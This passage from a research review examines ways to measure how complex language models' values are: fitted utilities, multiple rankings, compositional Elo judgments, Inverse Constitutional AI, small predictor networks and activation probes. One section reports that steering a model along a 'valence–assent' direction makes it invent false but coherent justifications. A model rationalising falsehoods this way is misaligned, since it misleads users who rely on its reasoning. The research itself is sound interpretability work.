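Other readers doubted that a model's answers to a questionnaire are good evidence of how it behaves. The claim about American lives suggests that GPT-4o would give skewed advice in a war, or accept more deaths among American workers if it ran a company, but nobody had tested either. The lead author replied that hypothetical preferences are still worth knowing about, just as most people would worry about someone who said they hated a nationality. The paper's closest evidence on behaviour comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-scoring option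 more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that models' behaviour diverges from their fitted utilities.

The reader who reran the experiments had noticed scores that put $600,000 above $800,000, which is surely an error in the estimate. The lead author attributed this to noise and said that asking about every pair often puts the amounts in the right order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also tests for such errors by correlating the number of lives saved with the fitted utility within each group. A low correlation would suggest that the finer details of the scores are noise, which would inflate any estimate of how complex the values are.

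### One ranking or several

More recent work suggests that one set of scores may not be enough. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. In the fourth set, taken from the Moral Machine experiment, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit.

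If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, a single ranking with equal noise for every item implies that it prefers A to C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this standard, called strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every case the shortfall was larger than a single noisy ranking would produce, and it persisted when they held the wording and the order of the options constant.

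This test doesn't quite rule out the model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own standard deviation. If three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, the Thurstonian formula gives 60% for the first over the second, 92% for the second over the third, and 69% for the first over the third. So the model can violate the standard even when its means are consistent. It can't produce a cycle of majority preferences, but Chawla and colleagues found one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

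A language model's choices may form cycles because each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, chosen at random. Majority votes can form cycles in the same way even when every voter is consistent. A statistical model fitted to the choices estimates a probability $\pi_k$ for each ranking. The effective number of rankings is then $e^{-\sum \pi_k \ln \pi_k}$, which is 2 for two equally likely rankings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split.

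| Model | Rankings for whom to sacrifice | Rankings for city populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Chawla and colleagues interpret the extra rankings as plural preferences, absorbed from millions of writers who disagreed with each other. The right-hand column gives some reason for caution. City populations have one correct order, which doesn't depend on anyone's values, yet it takes nearly five rankings to fit OLMo's choices about them. Patchy knowledge seems a likelier cause there, and something similar could add rankings to the moral column. The highest counts are also less reliable, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

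Extra rankings lengthen the description. Stating one ranking of 50 items takes about 214 bits, so describing a model with three unrelated rankings would take about 640, plus a few for their probabilities. If the rankings shared most of their order, the description would be shorter.

### Why coherence is not simplicity

Even if a model's choices fit a single ranking perfectly, its values could be simple or complex. The arbitrary ranking of 500 objects described earlier would pass every test of coherence, however intricate it is, because it has no cycles and a utility function with a freely chosen number for each object reproduces it exactly.

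Description length can measure coherence and simplicity separately. If a model had an unrelated yes-or-no preference for each of the 124,750 pairs of outcomes, describing its preferences would take 124,750 bits. If the preferences are transitive, a ranking that takes about 3,800 bits is enough, so coherence alone shortens the description by 97%. The more this ranking can be shortened, the simpler the values are. One sentence might replace it if the model ranked outcomes only by the money involved, but it couldn't be shortened if every outcome's place were arbitrary.

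How much a ranking shortens the description of a model's choices also depends on how often those choices may deviate from it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines whether models' judgments about seven moral principles fit one fixed order. Its lenient version requires a model's judgments to agree with the order at least half the time on every pair, and its strict version requires at least 90%. There are 5,040 possible orders, so specifying one takes only about 12 bits. An order that holds 90% of the time roughly halves the number of bits needed to record each answer, while one that holds 51% of the time saves almost none.

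A researcher can also make almost any behaviour coherent by describing outcomes more finely. If "a car, offered as option A" and "a car, offered as option B" count as different outcomes, a preference for whatever comes first is no longer incoherent. But this doubles the number of scores, which would add to a description length and would not show up in a test for cycles.

Some results in *Utility Engineering* bear on simplicity, although the paper presents them as signs of rationality. The logarithmic curves fit most groups closely, so two numbers could replace the separate scores for all the quantities in such a group. In larger models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the two match, the lottery needs no score of its own. In 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings, larger models'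 scores for the starting situations also followed more closely from the scores of their likely endings. In all three cases, some numbers follow from others, but the lotteries and scenarios are narrow, and the results don't show whether the 500 original scores have a shorter description.

### Rating acts and people

A model's moral judgments about people offer a more direct test, since a person's history contains many acts and the number of possible histories is enormous. If the model's judgment of a person is the sum of its judgments of their acts, a modest list of ratings covers all those histories. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Moral Composition Arena, to test whether models' judgments add up in this way.

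They collected 229 one-sentence acts, mostly from published psychology studies, and spread them over five moral foundations. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw two people at a time, each described by one act, and chose which was morally better. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess players. Every act starts at 1000. Before each comparison, the probability that act $i$ beats act $j$ is

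$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

and afterwards the winner gains $32(1 - p)$ points, where $p$ was its own chance of winning, and the loser gives up the same number. Two equally rated acts exchange 16 points. If one leads by 200 points, its chance of winning is 76%, so it gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't. The formula resembles the Thurstonian one in that a difference between scores sets the probability of a choice, but every act has the same amount of noise.

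An AI labeller had sorted the acts into extreme wrongs, minor wrongs, neutral acts, minor virtues and extreme virtues. For each foundation, the researchers picked one act at random from each of the four non-neutral levels, which gave 20 acts. They paired every two acts from different foundations to make 160 profiles, each describing a person who did both things. The models then compared the profiles, and each profile got its own Elo rating. The ten models made 29,134 choices, fewer than 3,000 each, so repeating the experiment takes little compute.

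For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the 160 profiles:

$$\text{profile rating} = \alpha + \beta \times (\text{rating of act 1} + \text{rating of act 2})$$

On average, the line explained 73% of the variance in profile ratings, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. So 22 numbers (the 20 act ratings, a slope and an intercept) account for most of the variance in 160 scores, whereas an unconstrained utility function would need all 160. The saving would grow with the number of acts, because 229 acts make 26,106 possible pairs and nearly two million triples.

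The 73% probably understates how complete the rule is, because each profile's rating is based on only 15 comparisons and is therefore noisy. Repeating the comparisons with new pairings and correlating the two sets of ratings would help estimate the highest percentage any rule could reach with ratings this noisy.

### Where addition fails

If profile ratings tracked the sums exactly, the slope would be 1. All ten models had a lower slope, with a mean of 0.862, so on average a 100-point difference between two sums corresponded to an 86-point difference between the profile ratings. The rating procedure accounts for part of this shortfall. Zhang and colleagues ran a synthetic judge that always added the act ratings exactly, and the procedure gave it a mean slope of 0.973 instead of 1. Correcting for that gap raises the models' mean to 0.889.

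The remaining compression may have causes other than a moral rule. Random errors in the act ratings flatten a regression line, and the synthetic judge's act ratings lacked the noise that a language model's inconsistent answers add, because the judge always chose the higher total. If two-act profiles are harder for a model to compare, its answers would also be less decisive, which would narrow the spread of ratings. The researchers therefore describe the slope as a fact about the two rating scales rather than an estimate of how the models weigh acts.

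The more interesting failure is what they call the extremity premium. Suppose one person pulled a stranger and an infant from a burning car, but once lied to a friend to avoid missing a television show. Another enforced a rule and gave a homeless person a spare sandwich. Profiles like the first, with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, had almost the same average sum of act ratings as profiles like the second, with two minor virtues (2119.0 against 2120.1). Yet the first kind had an average profile rating 35 points higher (95% interval 24.5 to 43.0), and the difference was positive in all ten models.

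The premium persisted in several checks. It was about the same when the researchers replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, and it rose to 40 points when they compared only profiles whose sums were within 20 points of each other. It held when they used human labels for the severity of the acts. Some acts had won or lost every comparison, so their ratings may have understated how extreme they were, but leaving those acts out raised the premium to 43 points. Among negative profiles, two minor wrongs beat an extreme wrong with a minor virtue. This fits the same idea, though the sums were less evenly matched.

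By the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time, so the premium makes little difference to any one comparison. It also makes the rule only slightly more complex. "Add the two ratings" would become "add them, but count the more extreme one for more", which needs one extra number for the weight of the more extreme act.

All ten models favoured the same profile in each of five close comparisons, but people seem less sure about such cases. The 25 participants who judged them sided with the models' average ranking 62% of the time, and the interval included 50%. When one profile had a much higher sum, participants agreed with the ranking 91% of the time.

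### A missed rule or shared noise

After fitting the line, the researchers took each profile's residual, the difference between its actual rating and the predicted one. The residuals had a mean correlation of 0.565 across the 45 pairs of models, whereas random error should be uncorrelated between models. When one model rated a profile higher than predicted, other models usually did too, which suggests a rule that the line doesn't capture.

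If each residual is the sum of a part common to all models and independent noise, the correlation of 0.565 equals the common part's share of the residual variance. The line leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, so the common part makes up roughly 15% of the total variance. A better rule, with the same terms for every model, could then raise the explained share from 73% to about 88%. The extremity premium would account for some of this increase. Profiles with a loyalty act also tended to exceed their sums by about 10 points, while those with a care act fell short by about 9.

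However, some of the agreement could come from the experiment's design. All ten models judged the same profile pairs in the same sequence, with the same person listed first. With only 15 comparisons, a profile's Elo rating depends partly on which opponents it met and when. If the synthetic judge's residuals under that same schedule correlated with the models' residuals, the schedule would account for part of the 0.565. Giving each model a different random schedule would be a cleaner test.

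The results from the ten models are also not fully independent, because all ten judged the same 20 acts. Only five of these acts are classed as minor virtues, and one of those is volunteering to treat contagious patients during a deadly epidemic, which many people would call heroic. The intervals around the premium account for noise in the models' choices but not for which acts were used. Repeating the test with 20 different acts would be more informative than adding ten more models.

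### What two acts cannot show

The Arena can't distinguish adding from averaging because every profile has two acts, so the average is always half the sum and both rules rank the profiles identically. The rankings can differ when profiles have different numbers of acts. Suppose a rescue is worth 200 points above neutral and sharing a sandwich is worth 50. Sharing a sandwich would raise a rescuer's score from 200 to 250 under adding but lower it to 125 under averaging. Earlier psychological research found that averaging describes people's judgments of character well. Comparing one-act profiles with two-act profiles would be an easy first test for language models.

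The profiles also never combine two acts from the same foundation, so they can't show whether a fifth kindness counts for less than the first. The acts in each profile are also unrelated. Returning stolen money matters more if the same person stole it, and a lie may look different if the next sentence reveals that it saved someone's life. A sum of separate ratings can't capture either case. The researchers shuffled each person's acts, so the results don't show whether early wrongs count less against a person than recent ones. All the evidence comes from one question in English that allowed no ties.

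Even a perfect rule for combining acts would need a separate rating for each act, which means 229 numbers for the 229 acts. An act outside the list would need new comparisons before the rule could be applied to a person who did it. A shorter description would have to predict the ratings from what the acts are.

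## Compressing preferences into a short list of written principles

A written principle such as "prefer the more honest answer" applies even to acts and answers that nobody has rated. If ten principles reproduced most of a model's choices, they would describe its values much more briefly than hundreds of fitted scores do. Researchers call such a list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that trains language models using feedback based on written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) reversed the method, starting with a set of choices and searching for a constitution that would reproduce them.

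### From choices to principles

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) was designed for preference datasets, in which each entry has a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer someone preferred. Companies use such data to train and rank language models, often without knowing what the labels reward. ICAI looks for the constitution $c$ that solves

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c$$

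Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices a language model $M$ makes when it follows the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. Like description length, this objective favors both accuracy and brevity, but it counts principles instead of bits, so a forty-word principle counts the same as a four-word one.

The search has five steps:

1. A language model looks at one labelled comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the label, such as "select the more polite output".
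2. Many proposals say nearly the same thing, so a clustering program groups them by meaning.
3. The program keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top $n$.

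A language model then uses the whole constitution to reconstruct the choices, preferably for comparisons that were not used in the search.

Findeis and colleagues first tested ICAI on planted principles, much as later researchers did with planted decision trees. One set of 30 comparisons followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. ICAI's constitutions often closely matched the planted rules. Skipping the last two steps, testing and filtering, worsened the results more than any other omission.

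They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people. GPT-4o's choices matched the majority labels about as often without a constitution as with one, so the test left almost no room for improvement. They therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o's choices matched only 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution, but 66% with a constitution derived from 65 comparisons.

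That is a large improvement, but a much shorter rule does better: choose whichever answer GPT-4o considers worse. GPT-4o on its own agrees with 27% of the reversed labels, so this rule must agree with the other 73%. In a larger test with 324 comparisons for the search, the constitution scored 61% and the shorter rule would have scored 66%. ICAI may have missed this rule because it proposes principles from single comparisons, where a specific difference between two answers is easier to notice than a general preference for bad ones.

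### Replacing people's labels with a model's

A constitution that reproduces people's labels describes people's preferences. To measure a model's own values, a researcher would have to replace those labels with the model's choices, but could keep the rest of the procedure. No published study appears to run ICAI on a language model's moral judgments, and refinements such as *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) also use human preference data. But two other studies have extracted written rules or reasons from models' decisions.

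Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, studied two guardrails, which are language models that label requests as harmful or harmless. For each decision, another language model suggested reasons for and against the label. For a request about how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, the reasons for calling it harmful included distressing imagery, and the reasons against included the culinary context. A program kept the reasons that fitted the words with the most influence on the decision, then merged similar reasons into general rules.

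The rules matched between 57% and 98% of a guardrail's decisions, depending on the dataset. The highest scores come from datasets made up almost entirely of harmful requests, where always guessing "harmful" would probably do about as well. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the rules matched 74% of one guardrail's decisions and 60% of the other's. A small group of people also read the rules and then predicted a guardrail's decisions on ten XSTest requests each. They got 60% right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few predictions.

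A reward model is a network that scores answers while a language model is being trained, so its preferences partly determine what the language model learns. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain the preferences of three reward models. The explainer sees two answers and which one scored higher, then lists features that may have made the difference. To check a feature, another model adds it to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. With the fully trained explainers, 38% to 48% of features raised the score when added and lowered it when removed.

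These explanations predicted the reward models' preferences 82% to 92% of the time, but those figures don't measure compression. The explainer was given the winning answer and wrote new explanations for every pair, so the number of explanations grew with the number of pairs. The researchers also merged the explanations for one reward model into general tendencies, such as favouring direct answers, a friendly tone and ordered steps. Testing how many new choices that short list predicts would measure compression. Reward models would suit this test well because they usually give the same answer the same score every time, so random variation would not limit the result.

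### The same principles, applied differently

Even a good list of principles doesn't make decisions. Something has to decide which principles apply and what to do when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, call this procedure the executor. They ran ICAI on three human preference datasets with six language models, making 18 configurations. Each constitution had 30 principles, which they gave to several executors:

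- A language model reads the whole list and chooses an answer.
- Under majority vote, a language model applies each principle separately, and a program counts how many favour each answer.
- Under priority vote, the program follows whichever applicable principle was right most often in training.
- Decision trees, used singly or in large groups, learn from the training data how to combine the principles' votes.

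They also tried refining the principles with a version called ICAI+, which tests candidates early on a small sample and discards the weak ones. A language model rewrites each middling candidate based on some cases that the principle gets right and some that it gets wrong. The table shows average accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
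|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Large group of decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Most of these averages have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The language model does clearly better than majority vote with the original principles, but the two are about equal with the refined ones.

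Two executors with similar accuracy can still make different choices. With the original principles, the language model and majority vote agreed 73.4% of the time. They would have agreed about 53% of the time if their mistakes had been independent, and at most 96% given their accuracies. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78.4%, so the choice of executor still changed more than a fifth of the decisions.

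Models also differ over what a principle means. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between models reflects real differences in interpretation. However, their figures suggest that noise accounts for more of it than interpretation does, since a single model disagrees with itself about 70% as often as two models disagree with each other.

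The weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, also lowers the average. It agreed with the others only about 66% of the time, while DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with each other on the refined principles about 80% of the time. That is roughly how often a single model agrees with itself, although the estimates for individual pairs are very uncertain. Better models might therefore remove much of this problem, but they would still need a rule for combining principles.

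### When two principles conflict

Suppose a constitution has two principles: "choose the more honest answer" and "choose the answer that causes less needless distress". A woman asks a chatbot whether her husband suffered in the car crash that killed him. She has shared the accident report, which states he was conscious for twenty minutes. Answer A gently tells her this, while answer B says he probably felt very little.

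The honesty principle favours A and the distress principle favours B, so majority vote produces a tie. The program Clifford and colleagues used breaks ties in favour of the first answer, so it would choose A, but it would choose B if B came first. Priority vote chooses A if the honesty principle had the better record in training, even if that record came entirely from questions about history and software. A language model might choose either answer, depending on what it learned about honesty and grief before it saw the constitution.

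The list also doesn't settle whether the principles conflict. The woman asked a direct question, so the distress of hearing the truth may not be "needless", in which case both principles favour A.

Adding "honesty comes first" would settle this case, but it would also favour a blunt verdict on a child's drawing over a kind one. The constitution would then need an exception, which may need exceptions of its own. Ranking 30 principles in a fixed order of priority takes about 108 bits. Specifying separately which principle takes priority in each of the 435 pairs takes 435 bits, and making that priority depend on the situation takes more. An ordinary constitution contains none of this information, so the executor has to supply it.

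### The length hidden in the executor

Like "be fair", a twenty-word principle is short only because the executor reading it supplies the rest of its meaning. In an extreme case, the executor is the model whose values the researcher wants to measure. The rule "Choose the answer you would normally choose" would then reproduce the model's choices as well as its randomness allows. The rule is seven words long, but its length is no evidence of whether the model's values are simple.

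ICAI therefore measures the length of a rule for a particular executor. Adding the executor's own length would swamp any difference between two constitutions, as with compressing a whole network. It is more useful to keep the executor fixed and check how much the constitution improves on an empty list.

The AlpacaEval results show why the empty list matters. A constitution didn't help GPT-4o reproduce the original labels, but GPT-4o needed one to reproduce the reversed labels. The two sets of preferences are almost equally complex, like a reward function and its opposite, and differ mainly in how close they are to GPT-4o's own preferences. The less a model's values resemble the executor's, the more complex they will seem. Whether a list is an adequate description also depends on which model uses it, since GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels even with the constitutions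 that helped GPT-4o.

Refinement makes some of the principles' implicit content explicit. Clifford and colleagues print the first ten principles from an original list and from a refined one for AlpacaEval. The original principles average 9 words and the refined ones about 17, mainly because many of the refined ones contain exceptions. One of them favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Across the 18 configurations, refinement raised accuracy by 3.9 points under majority vote but by only 1.0 under the language model. This difference would be expected if the language model had already been supplying many of the missing exceptions. The refined constitution looks more complex, but it is a more accurate measure of what the decisions require.

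Even a transparent executor changes the measured length. "Count the votes" takes three words, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number $d$ of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints, while a fixed order of priority needs only 59. Majority voting is therefore far more complex than a priority order when measured by decision tree size, even though the two rules are about equally short in English.

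### Accuracy against number of principles

The limit $n$ in ICAI's objective suggests a way to measure complexity. A researcher could raise the limit step by step from one principle and plot the best agreement at each limit. The curve should rise quickly and then flatten if the system's values are simple, but keep rising as the list gets longer if they are rich.

Clifford and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for majority vote. With refined principles, accuracy improved little after 20 to 30, so they chose 30. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of preferences from members of the public, accuracy fell beyond that point because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

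The best possible agreement can't fall as the limit on principles rises, because with a limit of 50, one could still use only the best 30. The fall in agreement must therefore reflect how the program chooses and combines principles. The point where a curve flattens may also reflect this, so the results don't show that people's preferences contain 20 to 30 considerations.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it can result from noise in the labels. A constitution with 65.5% accuracy is 62% complete if the best possible predictor would score 75%, but only 34% complete if that predictor would score 95%. Four people labelled each comparison in AlpacaEval, so one could estimate the best possible accuracy on that dataset from how often they disagreed. People's answers may also depend on how the question is asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of training on human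 feedback, points out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about. They may also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users".

The search may also have failed to find the right principles. In one configuration with the original method, at least half of the 30 selected principles applied to 0.4% or less of the 520 training comparisons, or about two comparisons at most. The principles' median accuracy was 100%, but a principle can easily be right twice by luck. Across all configurations, majority vote with the original principles scored 69.5% on training comparisons and 60.7% on new ones. Much of what the search found therefore didn't generalize. Refinement reduced the gap from almost nine points to under six.

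A low score is good evidence of rich values only if researchers have ruled out noise and poor search. They could estimate the noise by collecting repeated answers to the same questions, and test the search by checking whether it recovers planted constitutions of various lengths. If the search recovered a planted list of 50 principles, but the principles it found for a consistent model explained little of that model's behaviour, the model's values would probably be more complex than the planted list or depend on something that the principles can't express.

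Even a high score wouldn't show that the system uses those principles. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about social and ethical questions, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini scored 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's list included understanding the user's concern and covering more areas of conflict, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow. If an entirely different list works equally well, the number of principles in one list can't be the number of values the system has.

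These constitutions look worse when measured by description length, because the training sets are far too small to justify 30 principles. If each word takes about 10 bits, 30 principles of 9 words take 2,700 bits. Predictions that are right 64.5% of the time save only 0.062 bits per choice compared with guessing, so it would take about 44,000 choices to offset the length of the list. The largest training sets had 800 choices, enough to save about 49 bits, which is less than the 90 bits needed for one average principle.

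This limit matters less for measuring a model's own values, because a language model can answer as many questions as a researcher can pay for. Clifford and colleagues estimate that their published results took about 350,000 calls to language models and cost about $250. For a similar sum, one could ask a model thousands of moral questions, repeat each one to estimate the ceiling, and run the search with several executors.

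### The smallest network that predicts the choices

Another way to avoid an executor that already understands moral language is to train small networks from scratch to predict the choices, and to measure complexity by the size of the smallest network that succeeds. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained networks that could serve this purpose, although their goal was to study how a network makes moral decisions rather than to find the smallest one.

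Goel and colleagues trained a network on about 3.7 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save, and tested it on 1.7 million others. The network receives each of the two outcomes as counts for 23 features, most of them types of character such as men, doctors, criminals and cats. The version they chose, a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters, correctly predicted 77.1% of the test answers.

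Changing the network's size made little difference. A version with half as many numbers for representing each feature scored 76.5%, and a larger one with three layers scored 77.5%. A much smaller network might therefore do nearly as well. The similar scores could also mean that the networks were close to the ceiling, because people disagree about these dilemmas and the network receives no information about who is answering. Goel and colleagues report neither a baseline nor a ceiling for the human answers. The ceiling could be estimated from training dilemmas that several people answered, though not from the test set, where each dilemma appeared only once.

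A simple choice model gives a useful comparison. It assigns each feature $i$ a fixed weight $w_i$ and favours the left-hand outcome when

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\text{left}_i - \text{right}_i) > 0$$

where $\text{left}_i$ and $\text{right}_i$ are the counts for that feature on each side. Goel and colleagues extracted such weights from their network by having it compare characters in pairs, with a man's weight set to 1. On 350,000 dilemmas, the network and the weighted sum made the same choice 92.1% of the time. Always guessing the side that the sum more often favoured would have matched it 77.7% of the time, so the network covers about 65% of the distance from that guess to perfect agreement.

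The weighted sum therefore captures most of the network's behaviour with 23 numbers instead of 104,000. The rest may come from interactions between features, or from the network giving a fifth person less weight than the first. If the two sets of test dilemmas are similar, the sum should predict at least 69% of people's answers, even if it is wrong every time it disagrees with the network. It probably does better, because the sum and the network are most likely to disagree in close cases, where people's answers are also divided.

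At 8 bits per number, the weighted sum takes 184 bits to describe and the network takes 832,000. Suppose the weighted sum predicts 75% of people's answers, two percentage points fewer than the network. If the network saves 0.035 bits more per answer, it would take about 24 million answers to offset its extra length. The full dataset has 5.4 million, so the weighted sum would give the shorter total description. But if the network could be compressed to a tenth of its size, about 2.4 million answers would be enough, which is fewer than the dataset contains. The number of parameters, like any measured length, is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

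The executor problem also applies to the small network, because the experiment's designers chose in advance which features to record. The network never has to recognize a doctor in a story or discover that pregnancy might matter. But the list of features is short, visible and the same for every network, whereas nobody can list everything GPT-4o uses to interpret the word "honest".

Training the same network on a language model's answers to these dilemmas would allow a direct comparison with people. If the weighted sum predicted the language model's answers as well as the network did, 23 numbers would be enough to describe the model's choices in these dilemmas. If only the network came close to the ceiling, those choices would depend on combinations of features that the sum leaves out.

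## Testing for one shared moral representation or several

Written principles can't show whether a model's choices come from one internal score or many separate mechanisms, so researchers have also examined the model's activations. One recent study found a single axis behind very different kinds of judgment, while another found a separate direction for each of six kinds of moral content. These findings can both be right because the studies measured different things.

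### One axis for support and opposition

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave 175 statements on 40 topics, such as whether abortion should be legal, to Qwen2.5-14B. The model either chose between "A" for support and "B" for oppose, or gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it answered.

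They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. After subtracting the average activation, the first principal component is the direction $v$, of length 1, that maximizes

$$\sum_i (v \cdot h_i)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for statement $i$ and $v \cdot h_i$ is its position along $v$. The second component is the direction with the most spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The method never sees the model's answers, so nothing forces any component to match them.

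The researchers found the components using 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance in the activations. A statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with how strongly the model favoured support, and no other component correlated above 0.3. The two answer formats gave similar directions, so the component isn't just a preference for the letter "A".

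One number accounts for about 80% of the variation in the verdict, based on the squared correlation. But about three-quarters of the variation in the activations lies in other directions, which could well represent separate moral concerns. The direction with the most variation was also likely to match the verdict, because the model was preparing an answer and its answers were evenly split, which would make the answer the biggest difference between activations.

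In more informative tests, Lu and colleagues steered the model along the direction while it did other tasks. Pushing towards support made the model more likely to call a news headline positive, even though the possible answers were now "M" and "N". Steering also affected choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no detectable effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana".

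Steering the model along the same direction also changed its factual answers. When the researchers steered it against the truth, it often invented reasons for the wrong answer. In one case it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by saying that I comes before H. The researchers call this direction the valence–assent axis because it affects both how good or bad the model judges something to be (valence) and whether it agrees with a claim (assent).

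Such a general axis is weak evidence about moral values, because even a model with dozens of unrelated values would need some way to represent "yes". In the smaller models, positions along the axis matched the model's own answers better than they matched the truth, which also suggests that the axis represents endorsement. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to matter little for tasks that require no endorsement, such as adding 3 and 8.

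They also derived a second axis from statements about the alphabet and found that positions along the two axes correlated at 0.995. That correlation doesn't mean the axes point in nearly the same direction. Suppose true and false statements form two clusters 10 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction within each cluster. Positions along an axis through the centers of both clusters would still correlate at 0.95 with positions along an axis at 60 degrees to it, because both axes separate the clusters. The steering results don't have this problem.

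The main findings held in all eight models tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each model had a similar axis for the two answer formats, and steering along it changed both value judgments and sentiment. Pushing against the truth produced more false but coherent reasoning in every model. But five of the eight models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. All eight had also been trained to follow instructions, so the tests don't show whether the axis exists before that training.

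### Six directions for six moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for representations of moral content instead of verdicts. The study uses the six categories of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It has 40 sentence pairs for each foundation, each pairing a sentence that has moral content of that kind with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, a linear probe at each layer learned to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones using activations averaged over the whole sentence, which gave six directions per layer. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model trained only to continue text.

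The angle $\theta$ between two directions shows how much they have in common. For directions $a$ and $b$, its cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, like this model's, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle.

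If the model merely detected that a text was about morality, all six directions would nearly coincide, which Reblitz-Richardson calls collapse. If the foundations had nothing in common, the cosines would be near zero. The average cosine was between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer, an angle of about 75 degrees, and every individual cosine was positive. If each direction consisted of a part common to all six and an unrelated part of its own, the cosine would equal the common part's share of the squared length, or about a quarter.

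For comparison, the study trained six probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013, so the training method doesn't create the overlap by itself. But when six non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, because each direction also picked up whatever set those sentences apart. The study avoided this in the moral probes by pairing each moral sentence with its own neutral sentence.

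The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because care and fairness are both part of morality, while tense and topic have little to do with each other. Six emotions or six kinds of crime might well overlap as much as six moral foundations do. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common part could represent emotion rather than morality.

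### How well the directions are known

Each probe has 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences, and many different directions can separate so few examples. The test sets had only 16 sentences per foundation, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

The study checked the directions by repeatedly resampling the 32 pairs and retraining the probes. From layer 6 onwards, nearly all the new directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals, though earlier layers were less stable. Errors of this size would make the foundations look more separate than they are. If every measured direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors were unrelated, a measured cosine of 0.26 between two foundations would correspond to a true cosine of $0.26/0.8^2$, or about 0.41.

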